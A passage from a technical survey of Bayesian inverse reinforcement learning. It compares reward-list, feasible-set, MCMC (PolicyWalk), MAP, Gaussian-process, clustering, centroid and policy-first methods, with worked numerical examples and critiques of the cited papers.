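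The true reward function usually lies between the entries on a list. Suppose the demonstrator's true penalty for each muddy cell is 0.1, but the observer's list includes only penalties of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The demonstrator is four steps from a goal with a reward of 1. The straight path has mud on its second cell, and a six-step detour avoids the mud. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the demonstrator chooses only between these two routes, with β = 10 and γ = 0.9.

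The demonstrator goes straight with probability 0.62. The model predicts 0.80 if mud is harmless and 0.30 if it carries a penalty of 0.25. After 100 choices, 62 of them straight, the observer favours "harmless" over a penalty of 0.25 by about a million to 1, and more data would make the observer more certain of this wrong answer. The larger penalties fit even worse.

The error matters when a learner uses the result elsewhere. If three cells of a four-step path are muddy, the straight path is really worth 0.46 and the six-step detour 0.59. A learner that treats mud as harmless goes straight and loses 0.13. Arora and Doshi recommend measuring errors by this loss of value under the true reward function, because two reward functions that agree almost everywhere can still lead to very different behaviour. The observer could have spotted the problem by comparing the roughly 80 straight walks the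 model predicted with the 62 observed.

A finer list would fix this, but it soon requires too much computation. Halving the gaps between values means using nine values per weight instead of five. With ten weights, the list grows to 3.5 billion entries, and the three-day calculation takes three years.

The list may need even finer gaps between weights when the agent looks far ahead. If the reward is wrong by up to δ in each state, an action value can be wrong by up to δ/(1 − γ), which is 100δ at γ = 0.99. Suppose there are ten kinds of ground, each cell has one kind, and the weights range from 0 to 1. To guarantee that every action value is within 0.1 of the truth, the observer would need gaps of 0.002, which means 501 values per weight and about 10²⁷ entries in the list.

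Longer records also need finer lists, because the range of plausible values shrinks roughly with the square root of the amount of data. This is why Orseau and colleagues warn that their 50 values for the error rate might not be enough after a few hundred steps. If the true error rate is 0.1, then 400 steps determine it to within about 0.015, which is less than the gap of 0.02 between their values. With ten weights, four times as much data would need gaps half as wide, and so a list about a thousand times longer.

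Most of that work would be wasted. If the demonstrations narrow each of ten weights to a fifth of its range, only about one entry in ten million is still plausible, but the observer has computed a plan for each of the others too. Sampling methods can concentrate on the plausible region instead.

### Finding every reward function that fits

Some researchers have tried to describe the feasible set, which contains every reward function for which the demonstrator's policy is optimal, without listing its members. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, studied this problem in linear MDPs, where the rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features. This structure lets ordinary reinforcement learning cope with very many states. However, Lazzati and colleagues proved that to learn the feasible set, the number of observations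 of the demonstrator must still grow in proportion to the number of states.

*Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) proves with a simple example that the number of observations needed can grow with the number of states, even when the reward depends on a single number. The agent makes one choice between two actions. A single feature equals 1 for the first action and 0 for the second in every state, so the first action has reward θ everywhere and the second has reward 0. If the demonstrator always takes the first action, every θ from 0 to 1 fits. If it takes the second action in even one state, both actions must be equally good, so only θ = 0 fits. A learner that has seen only the first action cannot tell which case it is in until it has checked every state, so with 10,000 states it needs at least 10,000 observations.

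The same paper extends the result to suboptimal demonstrators and several broader classes of MDP. Knowing the demonstrator's whole policy would remove the difficulty, but an observer in a large domain sees only part of that policy.

This result assumes that the policy is exactly optimal, so it is not a lower bound for Bayesian IRL. Suppose an observer uses the Boltzmann model with β = 10 and sees the demonstrator take the first action in 9,999 states and the second in one. The likelihood is highest at θ = 0.92, so the observer would conclude that the exception was most likely a mistake. The feasible set, however, contains only θ = 0.

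### Scoring rewards by compatibility

Lazzati and colleagues' solution is to replace the yes-or-no test with a score, which they call (non)compatibility:

C(r) = J*(r) − J^E(r)

J*(r) is the highest expected return any policy could achieve under the reward function r, and J^E(r) is the expected return of the demonstrator's policy under r. A score of zero means r is in the feasible set. A higher score means the demonstrator would be giving up more return if r were its true reward function.

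In their example, someone who values a muffin at 1, a cake at 0.99 and a bad soup at −1 chooses the muffin. A reward function that swaps the values of the muffin and the cake has a score of 0.01. One that values the soup at 1 and the muffin and cake at −1 has a score of 2. Neither is in the feasible set, although the first is nearly right.

The score also removes the need to check every state. If the 10,000 states in the two-action problem are equally likely and θ = 1, a demonstrator that takes the second action in one of them loses 0.0001 on average, so leaving that state unchecked hardly affects the score.

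The CATY-IRL algorithm first explores the environment. Then, for any given reward function r, it estimates J*(r) by planning and J^E(r) from the demonstrations, and accepts r if the difference is below a chosen threshold. In linear MDPs with d features, it needs at most about H³d/ε² demonstrations and H⁵d²/ε² episodes of exploration, ignoring constants and logarithms. Neither bound depends on the number of states.

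Those guarantees still require a lot of data. For ten features, 20 steps and an error of 0.5, the formulas give 320,000 demonstrations and 1.3 billion episodes of exploration. These are worst-case figures, and the 2024 paper includes no experiments showing how much data is needed in practice.

A reward function can have a low score and still be wrong about actions the demonstrator never took. In the food example, a reward function that gives the muffin 0.99, the cake −1 and the soup 1 also has a score of 0.01, even though its values for the cake and the soup are badly wrong. The score also isn't a probability, so an observer who wants a posterior still needs a prior and a likelihood. CATY-IRL runs a separate planning calculation for each reward function it tests, so a list of ten million reward functions would still require ten million calculations.

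## Replacing the list with continuous reward parameters

An observer can avoid gaps between the listed reward functions by treating each reward weight as a continuous number. The reward function then depends on a vector of weights, w, and the posterior is a density over all possible values of w instead of a probability for each listed function.

In the mud example, a list of five penalties led the observer to conclude that mud was harmless. With a uniform prior over all penalties, the same 100 choices give a density centred on 0.10, the true value, with a standard deviation of about 0.02.

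With one weight, the observer can trace this density by scoring a few dozen penalties, but with ten it needs to find the plausible region without scoring everything else. This is usually done with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which proposes small random steps through the space of weights. It accepts or rejects each step so that, in the long run, it visits every region in proportion to its posterior probability. The average of the visited points estimates the posterior mean, and their spread shows how uncertain the observer should be.

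### PolicyWalk

Ramachandran and Amir designed an MCMC sampler for IRL called PolicyWalk. In its original form every state has its own reward, so w has as many components as there are states, and the sampler moves on a grid of points a distance δ apart. It starts from a random reward function, plans for it, and then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a neighbouring reward function at random.
2. Calculate the action values of the current policy under the new reward function.
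3. Check whether any action now has a higher value than the one the policy chooses. If so, re-plan, starting from the old policy.
4. Divide the posterior probability of the new reward function by that of the current one. Move to the new one with this probability, or with certainty if the ratio is above 1. Otherwise stay put.

The last step needs only a ratio, so p(D) cancels.

The second step is cheap because the values of a fixed policy π are linear in the rewards:

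V^π = (I − γT^π)⁻¹ r

Here I is the identity matrix and T^π contains the probabilities of moving between states under π. The inverse stays the same until the policy changes, so the sampler can reuse it. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the value of a fixed policy is the expected discounted total of each feature, summed with the same weights.

In the mud example, the straight path is worth 0.729 − 0.9w for a penalty of w, and the detour is worth 0.590, so the straight path is better when w is below 0.154. If the sampler proposes raising the penalty from 0.10 to 0.11, the best route stays the same and the sampler does not need to re-plan. Given the 100 recorded choices, 0.11 is about 0.90 times as probable as 0.10, so the sampler accepts the step about nine times in ten. A step from 0.15 to 0.16 changes the best route, so the sampler has to re-plan before it can score the new penalty.

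PolicyWalk re-plans by policy iteration, which evaluates a policy, switches each state to its best action and repeats until the policy stops changing. The new optimal policy usually differs only slightly from the old one, so a few rounds are enough. Larger steps would cover the space faster, but the sampler would reject most of them. It would accept a jump from 0.10 to 0.25 about once in five billion attempts.

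Ramachandran and Amir tested PolicyWalk on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states. Some demonstrators had learned a near-optimal policy, and others looked only a fixed number of steps ahead. The posterior mean was closer to the true reward function than the single reward function from Ng and Russell's method, and it led to better policies. On adventure games, a prior under which neighbouring states tend to have related rewards gave lower error than priors that treat each state separately.

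### What the convergence guarantee assumes

A sampler is useful only if the influence of its starting point fades reasonably quickly, a process called mixing. Ramachandran and Amir proved that PolicyWalk gets within ε of the posterior in a number of steps proportional to N² log(1/ε), where N is the number of states. The proof assumes a uniform prior and rewards no larger than a constant divided by N.

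They argue that the limit on rewards is harmless, because an observer can rescale the rewards afterwards without changing the optimal policy. But shrinking the rewards without changing β weakens the evidence from each step. In the earlier example with a northern and an eastern goal, if each goal were worth 0.01 instead of 1, a first step north would raise the posterior for the northern goal to only 0.504 instead of 0.82. The observer could compensate by making β a hundred times larger, but the guarantee also assumes that β does not grow with N.

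The N² formula also leaves out a very large constant. The proof contains a factor exponential in 4βN·R_max/(1 − γ), where R_max is the largest allowed reward. For β = 10, γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1/N, this factor is e⁴⁰⁰, or more than 10¹⁷³. PolicyWalk may mix much faster than this worst-case bound, but a user cannot work out from the theorem how long to run it.

### Concentrating on relevant states

A sampler with one reward per state spends most of its time adjusting rewards for states the demonstrator never visited. In *Improving the efficiency of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning*, Michini and How (2012) focused the inference on states similar to those in the demonstrations. They report that this converged substantially faster, to solutions of the same quality, when the demonstrations covered a small part of a large state space.

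*Bayesian Nonparametric Reward Learning from Demonstration* (Michini, 2013) describes the two changes behind this result. A kernel, a function that scores how similar two states are, determines which states are relevant. A cooling schedule gradually changes how readily the sampler accepts a less probable reward function. Cooling generally helps a sampler settle on a peak, but the samples then no longer show the full width of the posterior.

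The saving depends on the measure of similarity. If it is too narrow, the observer learns nothing about ground just off the demonstrator's path, and if it is too wide, most of the saving disappears. The sampler also still has to find the optimal policy for the candidates it scores, and the relevance kernel does not reduce that calculation.

### The most probable reward function or the average

An observer who needs only one reward function can look for the peak of the posterior, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, instead of sampling. In *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Choi and Kim argued that the peak is a better choice than the mean, because the mean averages over many reward functions that are inconsistent with the demonstrations.

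The example is a row of five states with two actions. "Forward" moves the agent one state to the right with probability 0.6 and one to the left with probability 0.4, and "reset" returns it to the first state. The first state has a reward of 0.1, the last has a reward of 1 and the others have none. At γ = 0.9, going forward is optimal in every state. The observer sees the optimal action in every state, knows that the middle rewards are zero and has to infer the other two, each between 0 and 1.

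Going forward is optimal in every state only if the first reward is less than about 0.26 times the last. Only about 13% of the possible pairs of rewards meet this condition, so the mean can easily violate it when the evidence is weak. Choi and Kim found that it did, even with a prior centred on the true rewards. The policy for the mean reward function chose "reset" in the first state with that prior and in the first two states with a uniform prior. The MAP estimate gave the correct policy with both priors.

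This does not contradict Ramachandran and Amir's proof that the mean reward function gives the highest expected return. Their proof concerns the return averaged over the whole posterior, whereas Choi and Kim fixed one true reward function. With enough demonstrations of going forward, the posterior mean would also move into the correct region.

The posterior's peak is easier to find than its mean. Choi and Kim proved that optimal action values are differentiable with respect to the rewards almost everywhere, so a program can climb the posterior by following its gradient. Each step normally requires planning and inverting a matrix. But a set of linear inequalities describes all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. If a new reward function satisfies the inequalities for a policy already found, the program can reuse the stored result. Reusing results made the search 1.5 to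 4.2 times faster.

Choi and Kim compared the MAP and mean estimates in gridworlds with 576 and 1,024 cells. When the prior matched the distribution of the true weights, the MAP estimate led to a smaller loss of value in every comparison. For 36 weights on the smaller grid, the loss was 0.16 with the MAP estimate and 2.21 with the mean. The results with a uniform prior were mixed. For 64 weights on the larger grid, the loss was 1.63 with the MAP estimate and 0.35 with the mean. They give no results for the mean with 576 or 1,024 weights.

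In a car-racing task with 3,150 states, a demonstrator who liked speed reached the goal in about 20 steps. The policy from the MAP estimate took 25 steps, and the policy from the mean estimate took 33. Both estimates made high speed about three times as valuable as it really was. The policy from the mean estimate spent longer driving fast around the track before finishing.

Ramachandran and Amir warn that the posterior usually has several peaks, and a gradient search for the MAP estimate may stop at one that isn't the highest. The MAP estimate also doesn't show how probable the alternatives are, which the learner needed to know in the earlier example with unfamiliar ground.

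### Rewards that depend on combinations of features

A linear reward function cannot express that one feature matters only in combination with another. Objectworld, a gridworld scattered with coloured objects, tests this. In one version, the reward is 1 in cells near objects of both of the first two colours, −2 in cells near only the first colour, and 0 everywhere else. A linear function with one feature for each colour would need weights of −2 and 0 to match the cells near only one of these colours, so it would give cells near both a reward of −2 instead of 1.

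Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, removed the assumption of linearity in 2011. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, in which a kernel determines how closely the outputs for two different inputs are related. Their main kernel is

k(x, x′) = v × exp(−½ Σ λₖ (xₖ − x′ₖ)²), with the sum running over the features k

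Here x and x′ are the feature values of two states, v is the overall variance of the reward, and λₖ is the relevance weight of feature k. If λₖ is 0, the feature has no effect. If λₖ is 4, the rewards of two states that differ by 1 in that feature alone have a correlation of only 0.14. The program adjusts the relevance weights together with the rewards, so it also learns which features matter.

An exact calculation with one point per state would require inverting a matrix at each step, which takes work that grows with the cube of the number of states. Levine and colleagues therefore fit the rewards at a smaller set of "inducing points" and interpolate the rest. For a grid of 1,024 cells, using 100 inducing points instead of one point per cell would reduce the cube of the number of points from about a billion to a million.

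In objectworlds of that size, 16 demonstrations were enough to learn reward functions whose policies were as good as those for the true reward. In a driving simulator, the demonstrator drove as fast as possible but slowed down near police vehicles. The Gaussian process was only slightly better than linear methods on the original road with yes-or-no features, but much better on new roads. This suggests that the linear methods had fitted the demonstrations with the wrong features. Levine and colleagues chose these tasks because linear methods struggle with them, and expect little difference between the methods when someone already knows the right features.

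The method searches for the most probable rewards and relevance weights but doesn't return a posterior. To make the calculation manageable, Levine and colleagues treated the interpolated rewards as certain, which discards the Gaussian process's estimate of their uncertainty. The search can also stop at a local peak, so they restarted it from several random points. The method still has to recalculate the action values each time the rewards change.

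*Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2013) kept the reward linear but let the program build new features. The user supplies simple yes-or-no features, and the program joins them with "and" and "not". In objectworld, the combination "near the first colour and near the second" would solve the problem with a weight of 3. A prior called the Indian buffet process favours a few combinations without fixing their number in advance. An MCMC sampler adds, removes or negates simple features, proposes new combinations and adjusts the weights.

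The program represented an objectworld reward function with four combinations, whereas an earlier feature-building method needed 21. People can also read the combinations directly, which is harder with a Gaussian process. However, the search is much larger. A 32-by-32 objectworld with four colours has 128 simple features. With four combinations, one pass of the sampler evaluates up to about 1,300 changes and must re-plan for each one that alters the reward function.

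Choi and Kim also applied the method to 500 taxi trips in San Francisco on a network of 20,531 road segments. The program learned that drivers strongly avoided hard left turns. Routes predicted from the posterior mean matched 48.7% of the distance driven, about the same as the new model's MAP estimate at 48.4%. A MAP estimate using only the simple features matched 46.9%, and the shortest path matched 32.9%. The trips typically had different destinations, and each destination defines a separate MDP, so the sampler had to plan many times to score a single set of weights.

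### Choosing which reward functions to plan for

PolicyWalk chooses its next candidate at random from the neighbours of the current one. Balakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Exploration of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Optimization*, instead use the results so far to choose which candidate to plan for next. They also use a Gaussian process, but theirs predicts how well each set of reward parameters will fit the demonstrations. After every planning call, the program updates these predictions and picks the parameters with the largest expected improvement over the best fit so far.

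A standard kernel works badly here because it assumes that parameters far apart will fit differently. Adding a constant to every reward, for example, can change the parameters a great deal without changing the optimal policy. Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore compare reward functions by how they rank each demonstration, τ, against random paths τ′ with the same start and length:

ρ(w) = exp(R(τ)) / [exp(R(τ)) + Σ exp(R(τ′))]

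R(τ) is the discounted reward along the path. If R is 2 for a demonstration and 1 and 0 for two random paths, ρ is 0.67. Adding 3 to all three values leaves ρ unchanged, so the kernel treats the original and shifted reward functions as the same. Calculating ρ does not require planning.

In a small gridworld with three reward parameters, the program needed an average of 16 iterations to match the demonstrator's return, compared with about 630 for Bayesian IRL. It succeeded in 70% of runs and Bayesian IRL in 80%. For route choice on the road network of Borlänge in Sweden, the program averaged 2 iterations and Bayesian IRL 98. Balakrishnan and colleagues count every iteration of either method as a planning call. PolicyWalk can skip planning when the optimal policy hasn't changed, so the true gap in planning calls may be smaller.

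These tasks had only a few parameters, and Balakrishnan and colleagues leave higher-dimensional rewards to future work. Their program also estimates how well reward functions fit the demonstrations, not a posterior over them. In a robot-reaching task, its later candidates fitted the demonstrations better but performed worse. One gave reward whenever the gripper was inside a large sphere around the target, so the robot could earn the reward without reaching the target.

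### Several reward functions at once

All the methods so far look for a single reward function, but a set of demonstrations may come from people with different goals. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, published in July 2026, sorts demonstrations into groups and infers separate weights for each group. Its prior, a Dirichlet process, does not fix the number of groups.

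Gibbs sampling updates one part of the model at a time while keeping the rest fixed. For each demonstration, the sampler calculates the likelihood under the weights of every existing group and under a new set of weights. It then assigns the demonstration to a group at random, favouring large groups and those that explain the demonstration well. After doing this for every demonstration, it proposes a small change to each group's weights and accepts or rejects the change as PolicyWalk would.

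On a 10-by-10 objectworld, the sampler correctly grouped all 20 demonstrations by which of two kinds of demonstrator produced them, in 500 passes that took 134 seconds. It was less successful at learning the demonstrators' reward weights. With all weight vectors scaled to length 1, the inferred vectors were on average 1.355 away from the true ones, close to the distance of 1.414 between two vectors at right angles. This large error is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the important weights as accurately recovered.

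To save time, the parallel version divides the demonstrations among several processors, called workers, and merges their results after each pass. The table shows the results for 100 passes. The last column measures how well the groups match the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance.

| Workers | Time (seconds) | Speed-up | Match with true groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2 | 1.00 | 0.800 |
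| 2 | 14.9 | 2.76 | 0.905 |
| 4 | 9.7 | 4.24 | 0.457 |
| 8 | 8.6 | 4.79 | 0.140 |
| 16 | 10.3 | 4.00 | 0.035 |

The groups become nearly meaningless at the highest speed. Each worker adjusts the weights independently, and the merging step combines two groups only if their weights agree to within a millionth, so one real group turns into several. Letting a single process update all the weights should fix this, but the paper leaves that to future work. For now, the useful speed-up is 2.76 times, with two workers, and the paper attributes part of it to spreading out the program's compile time.

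Parallel computing shortens the running time but doesn't reduce the number of planning calls. With 20 demonstrations and two groups, each pass tests about 22 new sets of weights, so 500 passes require about 11,000 planning calls even if the sampler stores the plans for its existing groups.

Even a single demonstrator may pursue several goals in turn. Michini's thesis describes a method that treats these as a series of subgoals and infers them from one continuous demonstration. In one experiment, a person moved a switched-off quadrotor helicopter by hand. The program inferred four subgoals, and another quadrotor then flew through them as waypoints.

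### Averaging over every consistent reward function

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, found a case in which the observer can calculate the mean reward function without sampling or planning. They first assume that the observer knows the demonstrator's whole policy. They then average over a bounded set of the reward functions consistent with that policy and call the result the centroid.

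For a Boltzmann demonstrator, every consistent reward function has the form

r(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) + (1/β) ln[π(a | s) / max π(a′ | s)]

V(s) is the optimal value of state s, and any set of values gives a consistent reward function. The last term depends only on the policy. It is 0 for the demonstrator's most frequent action and negative for the others.

Lazzati and Metelli use a prior that is uniform over reward functions whose optimal values and advantages lie within fixed limits. An action's advantage is its value minus that of the best action. The limits on the optimal values are symmetric around zero, so the terms containing V average to zero and only the last term remains. In the earlier gridworld example with β = 10, the demonstrator stepped north with probability 0.61 and in each other direction with probability 0.13. The centroid gives stepping north a reward of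 0 and each other move a reward of about −0.15.

Limiting the values also corrects a bias in the usual prior. Lazzati and Metelli prove that a uniform prior over rewards between −1 and 1 can make some policies more probable than others before the observer sees any data. Their prior gives all deterministic policies equal weight if the demonstrator is optimal, and they prove a similar result for Boltzmann policies. They use this prior only as a neutral way of averaging, and don't suggest that real reward functions come from it.

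In practice, the observer estimates the policy from state-action counts and takes its logarithm. The learner plans once, when it uses the centroid in a new environment. But the method works only for MDPs small enough to count every state, and it shares no information between states. If the demonstrator avoided one patch of mud, the learner can't infer from the centroid that it should avoid another. For a state the demonstrator never visited, the estimate gives every action the lowest possible reward, so the learner will tend to avoid unfamiliar places even if they are harmless.

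In simulations, agents following the resulting policies mostly tried to repeat what the demonstrator had done in the states it visited. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that earlier researchers had proposed the logarithm of the policy as a reward and found that it can fail in new environments. The formula also gives only the mean, so measuring uncertainty about the reward requires another method.

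### Planning costs and missing features

Continuous weights can save a lot of computation. On the 100-by-100 grid with dense transitions, planning for every entry on a list with ten weights would take 85 years, while a sampler that planned 1,000 times would take about three days. But each plan still takes just as long, and 1,000 plans may not be enough for the sampler to mix. For the robot arm with 10¹² states, even one plan would be impractical. All these methods except the centroid have to recalculate action values when w changes, or at least when the optimal policy does. Some later methods avoid this by inferring action values directly, and others train a neural network to approximate the posterior.

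A continuous density also can't make up for a missing feature. Suppose half the muddy cells are wet, with a penalty of 0.25, and half are dry and harmless, but the observer has only one feature for mud. The demonstrator walks straight through wet mud 30% of the time and dry mud 80% of the time, so 50 choices of each kind would produce an expected 55 straight walks out of 100. The posterior would then be centred on a penalty of 0.13 with a standard deviation of 0.02. It would give almost no probability to either true value, and more data would narrow it further. A Gaussian process or a learned combination would not solve this, because both can use only the features the observer has measured.

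## Policy priors based on features instead of state-action counts

The methods so far change how the observer handles the reward function, but nearly all of them assume the demonstrator follows a Boltzmann policy with a known β. The observer can also be uncertain about the policy and place a prior on it. To link the policy to a reward function, the observer can either draw a reward function and then a policy that suits it, or infer the policy from the demonstrations and then determine which reward functions it suits.

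### Reward first

*Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) starts with the reward. The observer draws a reward function from one prior and β from a separate gamma prior, then plans. The two draws determine a Boltzmann policy.

An observer who learns β needs a limit on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward and halving β gives the same policy. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis keep each expected reward between 0 and 1, which reduces this ambiguity but does not remove it.

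Their MCMC sampler proposes a completely new reward function and a new β each time. It accepts or rejects them as PolicyWalk does, but compares only the likelihoods. (The printed pseudocode also divides each likelihood by the prior density, which would cancel the prior on β, but the derivation in the text does not call for this.)

Drawing proposals from the prior is wasteful when the data are informative. In the mud example, 100 choices narrowed the penalty to a range about 0.08 wide, and roughly one draw in 12 from a uniform prior would land there. With ten weights that the data determined equally well, only about one draw in 100 billion would fall within all ten ranges. PolicyWalk's small steps avoid this problem, although they explore more slowly.

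Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis tested the sampler on random MDPs, in which each of four actions led to about a quarter of the states, and on random mazes, in which a move succeeded 70% of the time. The demonstrator followed a Boltzmann policy. After 10,000 draws, the observer planned for the inferred reward function, and the resulting policy consistently earned more reward than the demonstrator. This is possible because the demonstrator's mistakes are random, so an observer who works out the goal can pursue it without repeating them.

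None of the three rival methods (Ng and Russell's linear programming, PolicyWalk, and Syed and Schapire's game-theoretic method) improved on the demonstrator on average. The test favoured the new sampler because the demonstrators matched its assumptions exactly. The comparison may also be unfair to PolicyWalk, because Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis describe its likelihood as proportional to exp(β × the sum of the chosen actions' values), without dividing by the sum over the alternatives. With that formula, a reward function can score well simply by making every action valuable.

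### Policy first

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, extended the reward-first model to several tasks, each with its own reward function. They also proposed an alternative, because they considered the Boltzmann form hard to justify. It is more natural, they argue, to say how close to optimal the demonstrator probably is. They call a policy ε-optimal for a reward function if, from every state, it earns within ε of the best possible return. (This ε is a tolerance, unlike the error rate that Orseau and colleagues call ε.)

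The observer needs a prior over policies, a prior over ε and a finite list of reward functions, and then takes four steps:

1. Update the policy prior with the demonstrations and draw K policies from the result.
2. Plan for every reward function on the list, and evaluate every sampled policy under every reward function.
3. Fill in a loss matrix with one row per policy and one column per reward function. Each entry is the most that the policy loses from any state:

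   ℓᵢⱼ = max over s of [V*ⱼ(s) − Vⱼ(s; πᵢ)]

4. For each policy and each value of ε, share the probability equally among the reward functions whose loss is below ε. Average over the prior on ε, then over the K policies.

Here V*ⱼ(s) is the optimal value of state s under reward function j, and Vⱼ(s; πᵢ) is the value of s under the same reward function when following policy i. The last step uses equal shares, but they can be unequal if the observer considers some reward functions more likely beforehand.

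In the mud example, the demonstrator chose the straight path 62 times out of 100. Suppose the observer draws a policy that goes straight with probability 0.62 and gives ε an exponential prior with a mean of 0.1. The only choice is at the start, so only the loss from that state matters.

| Penalty for mud | Loss of the sampled policy | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.053 | 46% |
| 0.25 | 0.054 | 45% |
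| 0.5 | 0.193 | 8% |
| 0.75 | 0.333 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.472 | 0.3% |

No penalty on the list fits a tolerance below 0.053, so this calculation drops those tolerances and rescales the rest.

With the same list, an observer who used the Boltzmann model with β = 10 favoured "harmless" over a penalty of 0.25 by about a million to 1. The policy-first observer finds the two almost equally good, which is more sensible because the true penalty, 0.1, lies between them. However, if the list included 0.1, its posterior would stay at 51% even with unlimited data, because every sampled policy would still go straight 62% of the time. The Boltzmann observer learns more from how often the demonstrator chooses each path, provided the Boltzmann model is right.

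Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf prove a bound on the error that comes from using K sampled policies instead of the full distribution. For rewards between 0 and 1, the expected error in the value function is at most

(2 + ½√(ln K)) / ((1 − γ)√K)

At γ = 0.95 and K = 10,000, the error bound is about 0.70, on a scale where values can reach 20. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 585,000 policies. The proof has a gap, because it bounds the error in one state at a time but then states the result for the worst state. Allowing for 1,000 states would raise the bound from 0.70 to about 0.88. The bound applies only to finite lists of reward functions and does not cover the error from leaving the true reward function off the list.

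The number of planning calls depends only on the number of reward functions in the list, however many policies the observer draws. But filling in the matrix also takes one policy evaluation per entry, so 10,000 policies and 500 reward functions require five million evaluations.

### Results on chains and random MDPs

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf compared the two models on a chain of five states at γ = 0.95. With long demonstrations, the policy-first method was much more efficient, because it draws policies that already fit the data. The simplest reward-first sampler draws reward functions from the prior, and almost none of them fit. The policy-first method also consistently outperformed a learner that simply imitated the demonstrator, even though there was enough data for imitation to work rather well.

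The random-MDP experiments tested only the reward-first model. Each of 20 tasks had its own reward function and a single 50-step demonstration. Inferring a separate reward function for each task, with a shared prior, gave better policies than assuming one reward function for all of them, and the advantage grew with the number of tasks. These results support sharing information between tasks, but they do not show whether it is better to start from the policy or the reward.

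### Why counts do not generalise

The policy-first method depends on its policy prior, which Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf specify only as "a prior over a policy class". In a small MDP, the obvious choice is an independent Dirichlet distribution over the action probabilities in each state, which the observer updates by adding up state-action counts. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis had used such a prior only to smooth the estimated policies they gave to rival methods.

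With a flat Dirichlet prior, the predictions follow the same rule as Orseau and colleagues' formula for devices, with states in place of contexts. If an unseen state has four possible actions, each therefore has a probability of 1/4, whatever the demonstrator did in similar states. If a demonstrator passes through ten such states once each, the ten actions together have a probability of 4⁻¹⁰, or about one in a million, the same as under random guessing. Orseau and colleagues' 24 contexts came up often enough for the counts to be useful. With continuous states, a demonstrator will probably never visit the same state twice, so the counts would never predict better than guessing.

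Counts are especially harmful to the loss matrix because each entry is the loss from the worst state. In most unseen states, a policy drawn from the flat prior has no tendency to move towards the goal. In the gridworld, an agent that moves at random from a cell next to the goal has an expected return of about 0.4 instead of 1, so it loses about 0.6 under the true reward function and nothing under the all-zero one. If these were the only two reward functions on the list, the all-zero one would have a posterior probability of about 99.9% under the prior on ε used above. The observer would conclude that the demonstrator had no goal, based on cells the demonstrator had never entered.

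*A Bayesian Approach to Policy Recognition and State Representation Learning* (Šošić, Zoubir and Koeppl, 2016) describes this failure and proposes grouping states that share a policy. The observer then adds up the counts within each group. If the ten states above belonged to one group and the demonstrator took the same action in all of them, the record would have a probability of 1/286.

One action per state is too little evidence to decide which states belong together, so Šošić and colleagues use a prior under which nearby states tend to share a group. They simulated an agent circling a point by choosing among 24 directions, with eight local policies covering 16 regions of the plane. A grouping method that ignored location did little better than an untrained model after seeing ten paths of 100 steps each, even though it was given the correct number of policies. The best method used distances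 between states and inferred that there were eight policies.

On a grid of 441 states, the same grouping method predicted the circling agent better than two IRL methods did, because no simple reward for being in a state explains circling. When Šošić and colleagues instead used agents that were optimal for a simple reward function, one of the IRL methods was better with little data, but the grouping method overtook it as the data increased. A reward function summarises behaviour compactly only when the behaviour has a goal of that form.

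Grouping treats two states as either the same or unrelated. *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature and Policy Learning for Decision-Making* (2017) lets each state have several features and share them with other states. This approach needs fewer features and policies than grouping but takes more computation.

### Action values as weighted features

*Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments* (Tossou and Dimitrakakis, 2013) used features in both the reward-first and the policy-first models. The observer does not know the transition probabilities, so ordinary planning is impossible.

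In the reward-first version, the reward and the action value are both weighted sums:

r(s, a) = g_R(s, a) · w_R and Q(s, a) = g_Q(s, a) · w_Q

Here g_R and g_Q are lists of features, and w_R and w_Q are the weights. The link between the two sets of weights comes from a method called least-squares temporal differences. At each recorded step, the value of the action taken should roughly equal its reward plus γ times the value of the demonstrator's next action. Fitting w_Q to all the recorded steps gives

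w_Q = A⁻¹ Z w_R = C w_R

A = Σ g_Q,t (g_Q,t − γ g_Q,t+1)ᵀ and Z = Σ g_Q,t g_R,tᵀ, with the sums running over recorded steps

In the simplest case, the only feature is a constant 1. At γ = 0.9, each step adds 0.1 to A and 1 to Z, so C is 10. This is correct, since a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted sum of 1/(1 − γ) = 10.

The matrix C depends only on the demonstrations, so the observer calculates it once. Every candidate w_R then gives action values by a single multiplication, and the log likelihood is

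Σ [β g_Q(s, a) · C w_R − ln Σ exp(β g_Q(s, a′) · C w_R)], with the outer sum over recorded steps and the inner one over actions a′

The first term is linear in w_R. The second subtracts the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which is convex, so the whole expression is concave. With a flat prior, any local maximum of the log posterior is therefore also a global maximum. Bayesian IRL with optimal action values lacks this guarantee because the optimal policy changes with the reward.

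This convenience comes from replacing the optimal action values with the demonstrator's own. The values of a fixed policy are linear in the rewards, a property PolicyWalk also uses, but the values of an optimal policy are not. The demonstrator's values differ most from the optimal ones when the demonstrator makes many mistakes. Someone who stumbles one step in ten should value a path beside lava much less than an optimal walker would. Using the demonstrator's own values assumes that people allow for their own clumsiness, which may be realistic but is not the usual assumption.

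The demonstrations must also cover the features. If a feature is nonzero only for an action that the demonstrator never took, its row of A contains only zeros, so A has no inverse. For actions that the demonstrator took in some states but not others, the method relies on the features to extrapolate to the other states.

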